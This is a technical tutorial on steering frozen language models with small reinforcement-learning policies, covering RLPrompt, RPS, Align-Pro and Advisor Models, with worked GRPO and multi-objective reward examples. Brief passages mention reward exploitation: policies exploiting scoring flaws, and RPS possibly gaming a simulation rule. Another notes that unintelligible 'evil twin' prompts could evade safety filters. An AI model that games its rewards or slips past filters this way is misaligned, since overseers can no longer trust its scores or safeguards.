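# Steering a frozen language model with a small network trained by reinforcement learning, and combining its conflicting rewards

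## Frozen models, trainable policies and conflicting rewards

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. The usual way to adapt one to a new job is fine-tuning, further training that changes the network's weights (its internal numbers). Another way is to train a much smaller component, the *steering policy*, to influence what the large network produces. The large network is then called a *frozen model* because its weights do not change during training. The steering policy learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a scoring procedure rates each output and the training algorithm makes the choices behind well-rated outputs more likely.

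Designers often need more than one rating for each reply. A designer who cares about both accuracy and courtesy needs a score for each, and the two scores can conflict, as when a reply is accurate but rude. The training algorithm weights each output by a single number, so someone has to decide how to combine the scores.

### Tokens, weights, activations and logits

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A sampling routine picks a token and appends it, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text.

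Training sets a network's weights, which are the numbers in the matrices that multiply its inputs. The weights stay the same from one text to the next, while the activations are the intermediate results for one particular text. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, the activations at each token position include a running vector called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as adding to this vector twice. An attention block first adds information from earlier positions, then a feedforward block transforms the result and adds its own output. Because the layers update the residual stream by addition, someone with access to the network can add a vector to it too.

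After the last layer, one more matrix converts the residual stream into logits, one unbounded score $z_k$ for each token $k$ in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a model with a vocabulary of three tokens outputs logits of 2, 1 and 0, the token probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 2 to the third logit from outside the model changes them to about 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42. The third token is now tied with the first as the most likely, although the model's weights have not changed.

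### Why leave the weights alone

The plainest reason to keep a model frozen is lack of access to its weights. Companies sell many of their strongest models through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. *How to Train Your Advisor* (Asawa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that API customers cannot change the weights and can only work on the prompt. Some vendors sell fine-tuning as a service, but OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve version. Since May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there have been unable to start. In July the company also barred those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and the remaining customers will lose the ability to create new training jobs on January 6, 2027.

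Even people who have a large model's weights often lack the memory and computation to train it with reinforcement learning, according to *Universal Reasoner* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2025). LoRA, a common way to reduce these requirements, trains small matrices alongside the original ones. But a LoRA module has to fit the dimensions of the model it was made for, so an owner who moves from a model with 3 billion weights to one with 14 billion must train a new one.

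Training on one task can degrade a model's performance on others, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, reports that Thomson Reuters first tried commercial models and fairly simple LoRA fine-tuning, and that the models improved on the target tasks but lost other capabilities. This is a company's recollection without figures. The company responded by training a model with downloadable weights more heavily, so the case illustrates the problem better than it supports freezing as the solution. Freezing does guarantee that switching off the steering policy restores the original model, but while the policy is active, performance on other tasks depends on what it has learned to do on them.

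### Where a small component can act

A steering policy can write one fixed prompt for every input of a given task, or it can write new advice for each input, as the advisors of Asawa and colleagues do. It can also produce its own logits, which Kim and colleagues add to those of the frozen model before sampling each token. Or it can consist of a few vectors added to the frozen model's residual stream. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trains one such vector per layer and keeps all other weights fixed.

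These options need different levels of access to the frozen model. Steering with text works through any API. Adding logits requires the frozen model's scores over the whole vocabulary, and the two networks must share a vocabulary or have their vocabularies aligned. Adding to activations requires access to the network itself.

### The policy gradient

Suppose the steering policy writes text. For an input $x$ it produces advice $a$ with probability $\pi_\phi(a \mid x)$, where $\phi$ stands for its trainable parameters. The frozen model reads both and produces an output $y$ with probability $P(y \mid x, a)$. A scoring procedure returns a reward $r(x, y)$. Training should raise the expected reward,

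$$J(\phi) = \sum_{a}\sum_{y} \pi_\phi(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, a)\, r(x, y).$$

The gradient of $J$ is the direction in which to move $\phi$ so that expected reward rises fastest. Only one factor in the sum depends on $\phi$, so only that factor needs differentiating:

$$\nabla_\phi J = \sum_{a}\sum_{y} \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, a)\, r(x, y).$$

In this form the sum runs over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into an average over samples:

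$$\nabla_\phi J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a \mid x) \,\right].$$

This is the policy gradient. We estimate it by sampling advice, passing it to the frozen model, and scoring the output. We then adjust $\phi$, in proportion to the score, to make that advice more probable. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same score weights every token of the advice.

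The quantity inside the brackets no longer contains the frozen model's probabilities $P$. They still affect the result because they determine which outputs occur, but the algorithm needs neither their values nor their derivatives. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) show this more generally in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The log-probability of a whole episode splits into terms for the policy's choices and terms for the environment's responses, and the environment's terms have zero derivative because they do not contain the policy's parameters. Mathematically, a frozen model that reads advice and answers is part of the environment, like the physics of a game. Asawa and colleagues say that, in practice, one can insert a call to the large model into an existing reinforcement learning framework, just before the reward computation.

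The policy gradient is estimated from only one score for the whole attempt, whereas a gradient through the frozen model would carry information about how each word of the advice affected the output. The frozen model may also produce different outputs for the same advice, which adds noise to the estimate without biasing it.

The argument holds as stated only when the action is text. If the steering policy adds logits to the frozen model's, each token is sampled from the combined logits, so training needs the frozen model's logits but can treat them as constants. If the policy adds vectors to activations, those vectors pass through the later layers before they affect any token, so the gradient must pass back through those layers. Their weights remain fixed, but the computer running the training has to hold them.

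### Advantages and GRPO

Raw rewards make poor weights. If every output scores between 0.8 and 0.9, the update pushes up the probability of all of them, and the useful differences are small beside the common part. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(x)$ that does not depend on the sampled action. The expected gradient stays the same, because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero:

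$$\sum_a b(x)\, \nabla_\phi \pi_\phi(a \mid x) = b(x)\, \nabla_\phi 1 = 0.$$

A suitable baseline can greatly reduce the variance of the estimate (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*). The reward minus the baseline is the *advantage*, which measures how much better an output scored than the comparison group.

An older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. Shen and colleagues note that the critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles memory and computation. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, drops the critic. It samples several outputs for the same input and scores each against the rest:

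$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Here $G$ is the size of the group and std is the standard deviation. For example, if four pieces of advice for one input lead to outputs with rewards of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, the mean reward is 0.5. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.26, so the standard deviation is the square root of 0.26/4, or about 0.255.

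| Output | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.39 |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −1.18 |

The update makes the first piece of advice more likely and the last two less likely, and the second contributes nothing. (Some software divides by $G - 1$ where Shen and colleagues divide by $G$, which would shrink the first advantage to 1.36.)

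Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. Four outputs with rewards of 0.509, 0.505, 0.504 and 0.502 would receive the same advantages as those in the table, although a person might not be able to tell them apart. If all four rewards are equal, every numerator is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the group and the computation spent sampling it is wasted.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. The algorithm reuses a batch of samples for several gradient steps, during which the policy drifts away from the version that produced them. For each token it therefore computes the ratio $\rho$ of the new probability to the old one and maximises

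$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big),$$

where clip holds the ratio within the stated bounds. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token from the first output gains nothing further once its probability has risen by a fifth.

### The KL penalty

A policy that pursues reward alone can end up far from sensible language, especially if the scoring procedure has flaws to exploit. Most training objectives therefore charge for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL: the average, over the policy's own samples, of the log of the ratio between its probability and the reference's. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. The objective becomes

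$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

with $\beta$ setting the price of moving away. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Kim and colleagues use as their starting point: it is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}} \cdot \exp(r/\beta)$. Suppose the reference gives two outputs equal probability, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy chooses the better one 73% of the time, at $\beta = 0.5$ it does so 88% of the time, and at $\beta = 0.1$ almost always.

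In steering, the choice of reference affects which text the penalty constrains. If the steering policy writes text, a natural reference is the policy's own starting version. The penalty then limits how far the policy's text drifts from what that version would write, and limits the frozen model's output only indirectly. If the policy changes logits instead, the reference can be the frozen model itself, and the penalty applies to the final text.

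### Several rewards at once

*Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) illustrates conflicting objectives with a user who asks for help lowering a tax bill. Advice on tax evasion would be helpful in the narrow sense but harmful, while advice to move to a country with lower taxes would be harmless but useless to most people. Scoring an output separately for helpfulness and harmlessness gives a *reward vector*, a list with one score per objective. With $J$ objectives, it is $v = (v_1, \ldots, v_J)$.

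Some invented scores, each between 0 and 1, make the definitions concrete.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| A: evade the tax | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B: move abroad | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C: use an aggressive but legal shelter | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D: use the same shelter, with its risks left out | 0.5 | 0.4 |

One reward vector *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one:

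$$u \succ v \iff u_j \ge v_j \text{ for all } j, \text{ and } u_j > v_j \text{ for some } j.$$

C dominates D. Neither A, B nor C dominates any of the other two, since each gains on one score what it loses on the other. The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable reward vectors that no other attainable vector dominates. Writing $\mathcal{V}$ for everything attainable,

$$\text{PF}(\mathcal{V}) = \{\, v \in \mathcal{V} : \text{no } u \in \mathcal{V} \text{ has } u \succ v \,\}.$$

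If these four answers were the only possible ones, the front would consist of A, B and C.

GRPO's formula has room for one reward per output, and dominance alone does not supply it. *Scalarisation* turns each reward vector into a number by a formula, while an *indicator* rates a set of vectors, or compares two vectors or sets, by dominance or coverage. The most common scalarisation is the weighted sum,

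$$S_w(v) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} w_j v_j,$$

where the weights $w_j$ are non-negative, add up to 1, and express how much each objective matters. (They have nothing to do with the weights of a network.) With equal weights, C scores 0.60, A and B score 0.55 each, and D scores 0.45.

*Hypervolume* is the volume of the region that a set of reward vectors dominates, bounded by a *reference point* $q$, the reward vector from which one measures:

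$$\text{HV}(V; q) = \text{volume}\Big( \bigcup_{v \in V} [q_1, v_1] \times \cdots \times [q_J, v_J] \Big).$$

With two objectives, each vector defines a rectangle with one corner at the vector and the opposite corner at the reference point. Hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, with overlaps counted once. Measured from the origin, A, B and C cover 0.48. Adding D changes nothing, because its rectangle lies inside C's. If the reference point moves to (0.2, 0.2), the total falls to 0.16, all of it from C, because A and B each have a score no better than the reference and so cover no area. Mukherjee and colleagues rescale their objectives to run from 0 to 1 and measure from the origin.

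The *additive epsilon indicator* is the smallest amount that must be added to every score of one vector for it to match or beat another everywhere:

$$I_{\epsilon+}(u, v) = \max_j\, (v_j - u_j).$$

C needs 0.3 to match A because C is less helpful, while A needs 0.4 to match C because A is less harmless. The order of the two vectors therefore matters. The value can also be negative, because C could lose 0.1 on both scores and still match or beat D. To compare one set with a second, one finds the smallest addition that lets some vector in the first set match a given vector in the second. This is repeated for each vector in the second set, and the largest of these amounts is the result. By that measure, C alone is within 0.3 of the whole front.

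## RLPrompt: a small network that writes one prompt

The simplest output for a steering policy is one fixed prompt, used for every input in a task. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained such a policy in *RLPrompt*, and several later systems use the same setup. Many researchers at the time trained "soft" prompts, which are vectors fed to the model in place of words. Training a soft prompt requires access to the model's gradients, and the result fits only that model. A text prompt can be used with any language model, but it is hard to search for because you can't take a derivative with respect to a word. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ five-token prompts.

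A year before RLPrompt, Guo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient (Soft) Q-Learning for Text Generation with Limited Good Data*, used rewards to train a generator whose prompts made a small GPT-2 model write about a chosen topic. RLPrompt kept their learning algorithm, reduced the trainable part to a very small network and changed how training uses the rewards.

### One training step

Deng and colleagues built the policy around distilGPT-2, a compressed version of GPT-2 with 82 million weights, all frozen. They inserted a multilayer perceptron, a network with two weight matrices and a nonlinear function between them, between distilGPT-2's last layer and its output head (the matrix that produces the logits). The perceptron expands distilGPT-2's 768 activations to 2,048 and compresses them back to 768. Training changes only the perceptron's weights, which number about 3.1 million.

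Suppose the task is to tell whether a film review is positive. One training step runs in this order:

1. DistilGPT-2 reads the prompt written so far and outputs a vector. The perceptron transforms the vector, the frozen output head turns the result into logits, and a sampling routine picks the next token.
2. The policy repeats this until the prompt reaches a preset length, for example five tokens.
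3. The program joins a review, the prompt and a blank. A second frozen model, RoBERTa-large, computes how likely each word is to fill the blank. "Great" stands for a positive review and "terrible" for a negative one.
4. A reward function compares these probabilities with the correct label.
5. After scoring a batch of prompts, the program rescales the rewards and adjusts the perceptron.

The gradient in the last step passes back through the output head into the perceptron and stops there. It doesn't enter RoBERTa, the answering model, so that model could be used through an API that returns word probabilities. After training, the policy generates its most likely prompt, and the network is no longer needed.

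### Soft Q-learning

RLPrompt does not use the policy gradient described earlier. Guo and colleagues explain that policy gradients rarely work for text when training starts from scratch, because most samples are gibberish with zero reward. Their alternative is soft Q-learning. A Q-value $Q(s,a)$ is the future reward to expect after adding token $a$ to the text $s$. "Soft" refers to a bonus for keeping the choice of tokens random. With that bonus, the best policy is a softmax over the Q-values:

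$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}} = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}.$$

A language model also puts its logits through a softmax, so one can train the logits as Q-values without an extra network.

The optimal policy satisfies an equation at every token, here without discounting of later rewards:

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t+1}) = r_t - \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t).$$

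A prompt earns nothing until it is complete. Adding up the equations for all its tokens therefore cancels the intermediate values and leaves only the final reward $r$:

$$V(s_1) = r - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(z_t \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1}).$$

To train the policy, RLPrompt samples a prompt $z$, computes the difference between the two sides and adjusts the weights to shrink the square of that difference. The sum can start at any token, so one final reward gives a target for every position in the prompt. Each update also changes the logits of tokens that the policy did not pick, because the softmax includes every token's logit. Guo and colleagues' method could also learn from existing text, but RLPrompt trains only on prompts that its own policy samples.

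Rearranging the last equation gives the probability of a whole prompt as $e^{r}/e^{V(s_1)}$, which is proportional to the exponential of its reward, so the size of the rewards strongly affects the policy. If rewards ran from 0 to 1, the optimal policy would be only 2.7 times as likely to choose the best prompt as the worst, which is close to random choice among $10^{23}$ candidates.

For classification, Deng and colleagues base the reward on the gap between the probability of the correct label and that of the most likely wrong one. They multiply the gap by 200 if the answer is right and by 180 if it is wrong. When RoBERTa classifies a review, a gap of 0.1 gives a reward of 20 and a gap of −0.1 gives −18. They use this formula because a policy can increase a simpler reward, such as the probability of the correct label, without getting more answers right.

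RLPrompt's other task, rewriting a review with the opposite sentiment, has a different problem because some reviews are much easier to rewrite than others. A mediocre prompt can score well just because it was tested on an easy review. RLPrompt therefore scores several prompts on the same review and rescales their rewards with the formula that GRPO later used for its advantages, but uses the result in the soft Q-learning loss.

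### The results of 2022

For classification, each method had 16 labelled examples per class. The table gives accuracy in percent on three of the seven datasets and the average over all seven.

| Method | Film reviews, 2 classes (SST-2) | Yelp reviews, 5 classes | News topics (AG's News) | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning RoBERTa-large | 80.6 | 51.0 | 84.9 | 69.5 |
| Handwritten prompt | 82.8 | 42.1 | 76.9 | 68.6 |
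| Worked examples in the prompt | 85.9 | 49.4 | 74.9 | 72.2 |
| Soft prompt | 73.8 | 49.1 | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| RLPrompt, five tokens | 92.5 | 44.8 | 80.2 | 75.8 |

RLPrompt's lead comes from the two-class sentiment tasks. Fine-tuning beat it on news topics, five-class reviews, and additional datasets that mostly had more classes. Five tokens may hold enough information to make a model apply a distinction it already makes, but too little for a task with many categories.

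In the rewriting experiment, GPT-2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, wrote the new reviews. The reward was the sum of two scores, one for preserving the content and one for reaching the target sentiment. The final evaluation was stricter, multiplying each sentence's scores for content, sentiment and fluency and then averaging the products. On this measure the learned prompts averaged 61.4 and the handwritten ones 53.4, but the handwritten prompts varied widely and the best scored 62.3. Learning thus spared the user a search through wordings but did not find a better prompt than the best handwritten one. The training reward also left out fluency, which the evaluation included. MORL-Prompt, covered in a later section, trains the same architecture on three rewards.

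These figures are for models from 2019, which were not trained to follow instructions. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) calls the original goal of replacing handwritten prompts "somewhat obsolete", because newer models respond much better to plain language.

### Prompts that people cannot read

Many of RLPrompt's prompts are strings of loosely related words and punctuation that nobody would write as an instruction. To test whether this was an accident of the search, Deng and colleagues restricted the policy to fluent text. The resulting prompts were more natural but worked much less well. One of them, for making reviews positive, was "I love my life (". It is easy to read, but a reader couldn't tell from it that the task is to rewrite a review.

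The unreadable prompts also transferred to other models. Those learned on a small model generally did as well or better on a larger one, while those learned on a large model lost much of their effect on a small one. Some transferred between RoBERTa, which fills in blanks, and GPT-2, which continues text. One can therefore train a prompt on a small model, using less compute, and then use it on a large one. The transfer also suggests that the prompts rely on something the models have in common rather than a quirk of one set of weights.

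Later work found the same effect with other search methods. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) started from ordinary prompts and found unintelligible substitutes that produce similar behaviour and transfer between models. They warn that such strings could evade safety filters. *Evil twins are not that evil* repeats an example in which several language models are more likely to explain star formation after "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" than after a plain question. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) reports that machine-generated prompts activate different neurons from natural ones, so a model may not be converting the gibberish into an ordinary request internally.

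Inspection can still reveal what some of the tokens in a prompt do. Rakotonirina and colleagues searched for ten-token prompts that made the language model Pythia-6.9B produce a given sentence exactly, and analyzed 208 of them. They could shorten 73% of these prompts without changing the output, by 2.6 tokens on average. They could almost never remove the last token, which usually formed a natural phrase with the first word of the output and was therefore the most legible part of the prompt. Among the remaining tokens, some were fillers that hundreds of unrelated words could replace, and others were keywords loosely connected to the output that only near-synonyms could replace.

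The four researchers then marked by eye which tokens looked important. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 possible replacements, against 15 for the rest, so their judgement was better than chance. However, they could see the output while they judged, and judging would be harder with only the prompt. These prompts also came from a gradient search for one exact sentence, whereas RLPrompt looks for a string that works across a whole task. It is safer to test a prompt of RLPrompt's kind like an unfamiliar program, by running it on many inputs, deleting and replacing tokens, and watching what changes. The list of tokens is short and complete, which helps with such tests, but reading it does not reveal what the prompt will do on an untried input.

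### RPS: choosing a prompt at each turn of a dialogue

RLPrompt's policy writes its prompt without seeing the input, but in a conversation the best next instruction depends on what the other person has already revealed. *RPS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, April 2026) simulates a lawyer interviewing a client who is accused of a crime and prefers to hide unfavourable facts. One language model plays the lawyer and another plays the client. Before each question, a steering policy picks an instruction for the lawyer from a pool that people wrote in advance. The instructions are several paragraphs long and describe open-ended, narrowly factual, cross-checking or confrontational styles of questioning.

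This policy no longer needs an output head over a vocabulary. It is a Q-network with four layers, which takes in the facts collected so far and the dialogue, and estimates the total future reward of each instruction in the pool. The reward for a turn is the share of the remaining distance to the full facts that the turn closes:

$$r_t = \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{d_{t-1}}.$$

A turn that cuts the distance from 0.8 to 0.6 gets a reward of 0.25, and so does a later turn that cuts it from 0.2 to 0.15, because the reduction is divided by the distance before the turn. Without this division, the reward for the last and hardest facts would be almost zero.

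The cases come from Chinese criminal records: 1,000 are original, and a language model padded another 1,000 with plausible extra detail. Wang and colleagues trained on half of each set. They compared RPS with each instruction used alone, with no special instruction, with instructions that a language model wrote as it went, and with a method that edits prompts by cutting and rephrasing. They also built a version of RLPrompt with a frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B model, a trainable perceptron and five-token prompts that depend on the recent dialogue.

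By the end of the ten-turn dialogues, RPS was ahead of the fixed instructions, the invented instructions and the lawyer without special instructions on both sets of cases, though it started behind on the padded cases. Wang and colleagues compared it with the prompt-editing method and the RLPrompt version only on the original cases, where it beat both. The RLPrompt version did no better than the fixed instructions in most comparisons, and Wang and colleagues conclude that token-by-token search captures little legal knowledge. But the RLPrompt version used only five tokens, while the fixed instructions contained several paragraphs of professional advice.

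The dialogue results are plotted as curves without stated values. The only exact figures come from an artificial test in which the "client" is a mixture of three bell curves and the questions are numbers. A learned policy kept the KL divergence between its estimate and the truth at about 0.01. With random questions to a biased client, the divergence was 3.36 and rose to 3.51. The test used a different learning algorithm and no pool of prompts, so it is weak evidence about RPS itself.

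Two features of the dialogue test weaken its result. First, the score averages how similar each fact the lawyer extracted is to the closest true fact, so a lawyer who learned one fact perfectly and missed ten would get full marks. Second, the simulated client is instructed to answer honestly whenever a question directly targets an unfavourable fact. The confrontational instruction tells the lawyer that clients behave this way, so the policy could succeed by learning a rule of the simulation that real clients may not follow.

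RPS is easier to inspect than RLPrompt because people wrote every instruction it can issue. An inspector can read a log of the instructions RPS chose, but can't see why the network chose them.

### Align-Pro: how close can prompting come to fine-tuning?

Neither system has a theory of how much performance a user loses by keeping the large model frozen. *Align-Pro* (Trivedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tries to bound this loss. Its steering policy, the prompter, rewrites each input $x$ into a prompt $x'$, which the frozen model $\pi_F$ answers. (Advisor Models, covered in the next section, also write text for each input.) Training maximises the average reward $R(x, x')$ of the frozen model's answers, minus a KL penalty with weight $\lambda$ for moving away from the prompter's starting version $\rho_0$. The best prompter $\rho^*$ is therefore proportional to $\rho_0 \cdot \exp(R/\lambda)$,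 the form already given for KL-penalised training.

The standard of comparison is $\pi^*$, the result of ideal fine-tuning with its own KL penalty. Trivedi and colleagues split the reward gap between $\pi^*$ and the prompted model into two parts. One is the gap between $\pi^*$ and the frozen model on the original input, which no prompter can affect. The other is the difference that rewriting makes. Bounding both gives

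$$\text{gap} \le r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{TV}(\pi^*, \pi_F)\big] + r_{\max}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{TV}(\pi_F(\cdot \mid x), \pi_F(\cdot \mid x'))\big] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\rho^* \| \rho_0)\big].$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. The first term grows with the change that fine-tuning would make. The second measures how much the answers shift when the untrained prompter rewrites the input. The third offsets the first two to account for training the prompter.

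The bound is too weak to support the inference by Trivedi and colleagues that a limited departure from $\rho_0$ can be enough to match fine-tuning. Because $\rho^*$ is optimal, the credit cannot exceed the reward gained by training the prompter. If no rewriting of the prompt gets better answers from the frozen model, training leaves the prompter unchanged, the credit is zero, and the gap remains.

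The credit can also be far smaller than the real gain. For example, if two rewritings are equally likely at the start and have average rewards of 1 and 0, training at $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the expected reward by 0.38, but the credit is only 0.16. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gain rises to 0.50 while the credit falls to 0.07. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the loss, but not a reliable estimate of it. A lower bound would show what prompting cannot achieve, but Trivedi and colleagues leave that to future work.

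Their prompters are complete language models, Phi-3.5-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which they trained with PPO. A survey by Sharma, Mehta and Raina (2025), in *RLHF*, instead describes a "prompt transformer" with 20 million parameters that reaches 92% of the win rate of a fully fine-tuned Llama-3-70B. The original paper contains no such experiment. Its prompters steer models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. In each test, GPT-4 compares 100 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the prompted model and the other from the same model without a prompter.

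The prompted model won more often than it lost in 11 of the 12 tests. Its best result was 67 wins to 23, and its worst was a tie at 46. Its average reward was between those of the plain frozen model and a fine-tuned one. None of the comparisons included an untrained prompter, so part of the improvement may come from having a second language model rephrase the question.

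## Advisor Models: a small language model that advises a large one

An advisor adds guidance written for each input to the user's question, whereas the prompters in Align-Pro rewrite the question itself. Asawa and colleagues train such advisors with GRPO and call the method Advisor Models. Two earlier systems also used a small language model as an advisor, but both first taught it what good guidance looks like.

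### Hints and plans: the forerunners

Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, trained T5 models with 220 and 750 million weights to write hints for ChatGPT and other models behind an API. The hint was a list of keywords for a news summary, and for a booking assistant it was a code for what the next reply should do, such as offering hotels and asking which area the user prefers. They first trained the T5 model to imitate sample hints taken from the training data. They then trained it with a variant of PPO, using a reward based on the large model's output and a KL penalty for moving away from the imitating version.

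With 80 training dialogues for the booking assistant, imitation raised ChatGPT's overall score from 68.4 to 82.8, and reinforcement learning raised it further to 96.7. With 800 dialogues, imitation did no better, reaching 80.5, while reinforcement learning brought the score to 99.6. In the 80-dialogue experiment, most of the gain from reinforcement learning was in something the reward did not measure directly. The reward was word overlap with a reference reply, which fell slightly on the test set, from 11.2 to 10.2, while the rate at which the assistant supplied everything the user had asked for rose from 66.5% to 82.2%.

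*Matryoshka* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024; published in 2025 as *Matryoshka Pilot*) used Llama-3-8B to guide a large model by writing plans, breaking problems into parts or summarising a user's history. The small model first learned to imitate guidance written by GPT-4. It then learned from pairs of its own attempts, one that had led the large model to succeed and one that had not. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes the better text in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. On 134 simulated household tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded in 81.3% with guidance from an untuned small model and 95.5% with guidance from the trained one. Most of the improvement came from one of the six kinds of task, where success rose from 11% to 100%.

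Asawa and colleagues removed the imitation stage and the prescribed formats. Their advisor starts as an ordinary open-weight model, usually from the Qwen family, with a short instruction to give advice.

### Where the advisor comes in

In the two-step design, the advisor reads the input and writes advice, then the frozen model reads both and answers.

In the three-step design, the frozen model first attempts the question, the advisor comments on the attempt, and the frozen model then revises its answer. Checking an attempt is easier than giving advice without one, and Asawa and colleagues found that the advisor learned the tax task described below more effectively this way. In use, the design needs two calls to the frozen model per question. During training, the first attempts can be computed once and stored.

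The multi-turn design is for agents, language models that act in several steps, such as by running commands on a computer. The advisor gives advice before the agent acts, reads a record of the agent's next few actions and their results, and then advises again. Asawa and colleagues also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for advice, but the strong models almost never asked. *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the small model a larger role, in which it takes the user's place and prompts the large model over several turns.

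### One update, step by step

Suppose we use the three-step design to calculate someone's tax bill, with GPT-4.1 mini as the frozen model. The advisor reads the tax profile, the filing instructions and the stored first attempt $y_0$, and samples eight pieces of advice. The training program sends each piece to GPT-4.1 mini through the API and receives one revised answer for each. The reward is 1 if the revised answer has the correct amount and 0 otherwise.

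If three of the eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. The three successful pieces of advice get an advantage of 1.29 and the other five get −0.77. The program then computes the gradient for the advisor's parameters $\phi$. Leaving out clipping, it is

$$\nabla_\phi J \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} A_i \sum_t \nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(a_{i,t} \mid x, y_0, a_{i,<t}),$$

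where $a_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of the $i$-th piece of advice. As in the general policy gradient, the frozen model's probabilities do not appear. GPT-4.1 mini's eight answers affect only the advantages $A_i$.

Averaging over several answers per piece of advice would reduce the noise from GPT-4.1 mini's random sampling. The 2023 hint-writing system averaged over four answers. Asawa and colleagues describe this option but could not afford it.

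The number of calls explains why. Training on 200 examples for 20 epochs (passes through the data) with groups of eight takes

$$200 \times 20 \times 8 = 32{,}000$$

calls to the frozen model. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a model such as GPT-5, and averaging four answers would make it 128,000 calls. They therefore trained every advisor with a cheap frozen model and afterwards tried it on expensive ones.

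### Tax returns and Kalamang

The tax task comes from RuleArena, a benchmark in which a model receives complete filing instructions and calculates the amount owed or refunded. Asawa and colleagues used the 100 cases at its easiest level, 75 for training and 25 for testing. A second task is translating Kalamang, a language with very little written material, into English, with 200 sentences for training and 50 for testing. The frozen model receives each sentence with translations of similar fragments. The reward is chrF, which measures how many short character sequences the translation shares with the correct one. The baselines include GEPA, which searches for one good prompt for the whole task.

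| Set-up | Tax, GPT-4.1 mini (% correct) | Kalamang, GPT-4o mini (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 64.8 | 33.1 |
| GEPA | 58.4 | 33.0 |
| Untrained advisor | 52.0 | 33.2 |
| Trained advisor | 76.8 | 45.8 |

On Kalamang, the trained advisor closed about two thirds of the gap to a human expert, who scored 51.6. A Llama advisor trained the same way reached 42.5, so the result does not depend on using Qwen models.

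The untrained tax advisor lowered the score, probably because its poor comments led GPT-4.1 mini to change correct answers. Training reversed this loss and brought the score to 12 points above the score with no advisor. With 25 test cases, 12 points is three tax returns. All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8%, which would be consistent with five runs over the 25 cases. Repeated runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they don't reduce the uncertainty from testing on so few tax returns.

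### Combining correctness and speed in one reward

The third task has two objectives. An agent must fix faults in Tenacity, a Python library, and should do so in few steps. The reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if unresolved} \\ 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \dfrac{40 - \text{steps}}{40} & \text{if resolved.} \end{cases}$$

The agent may take at most 40 steps, and a run that reaches the limit counts as unresolved. A fix in 10 steps earns 0.875 and a fix in 30 steps earns 0.625. Any fix earns more than a failure, which earns 0. The formula is a scalarisation by product and simplifies to $r = c\,(1 - \text{steps}/80)$, where $c$ is 1 for a resolved fault and 0 otherwise.

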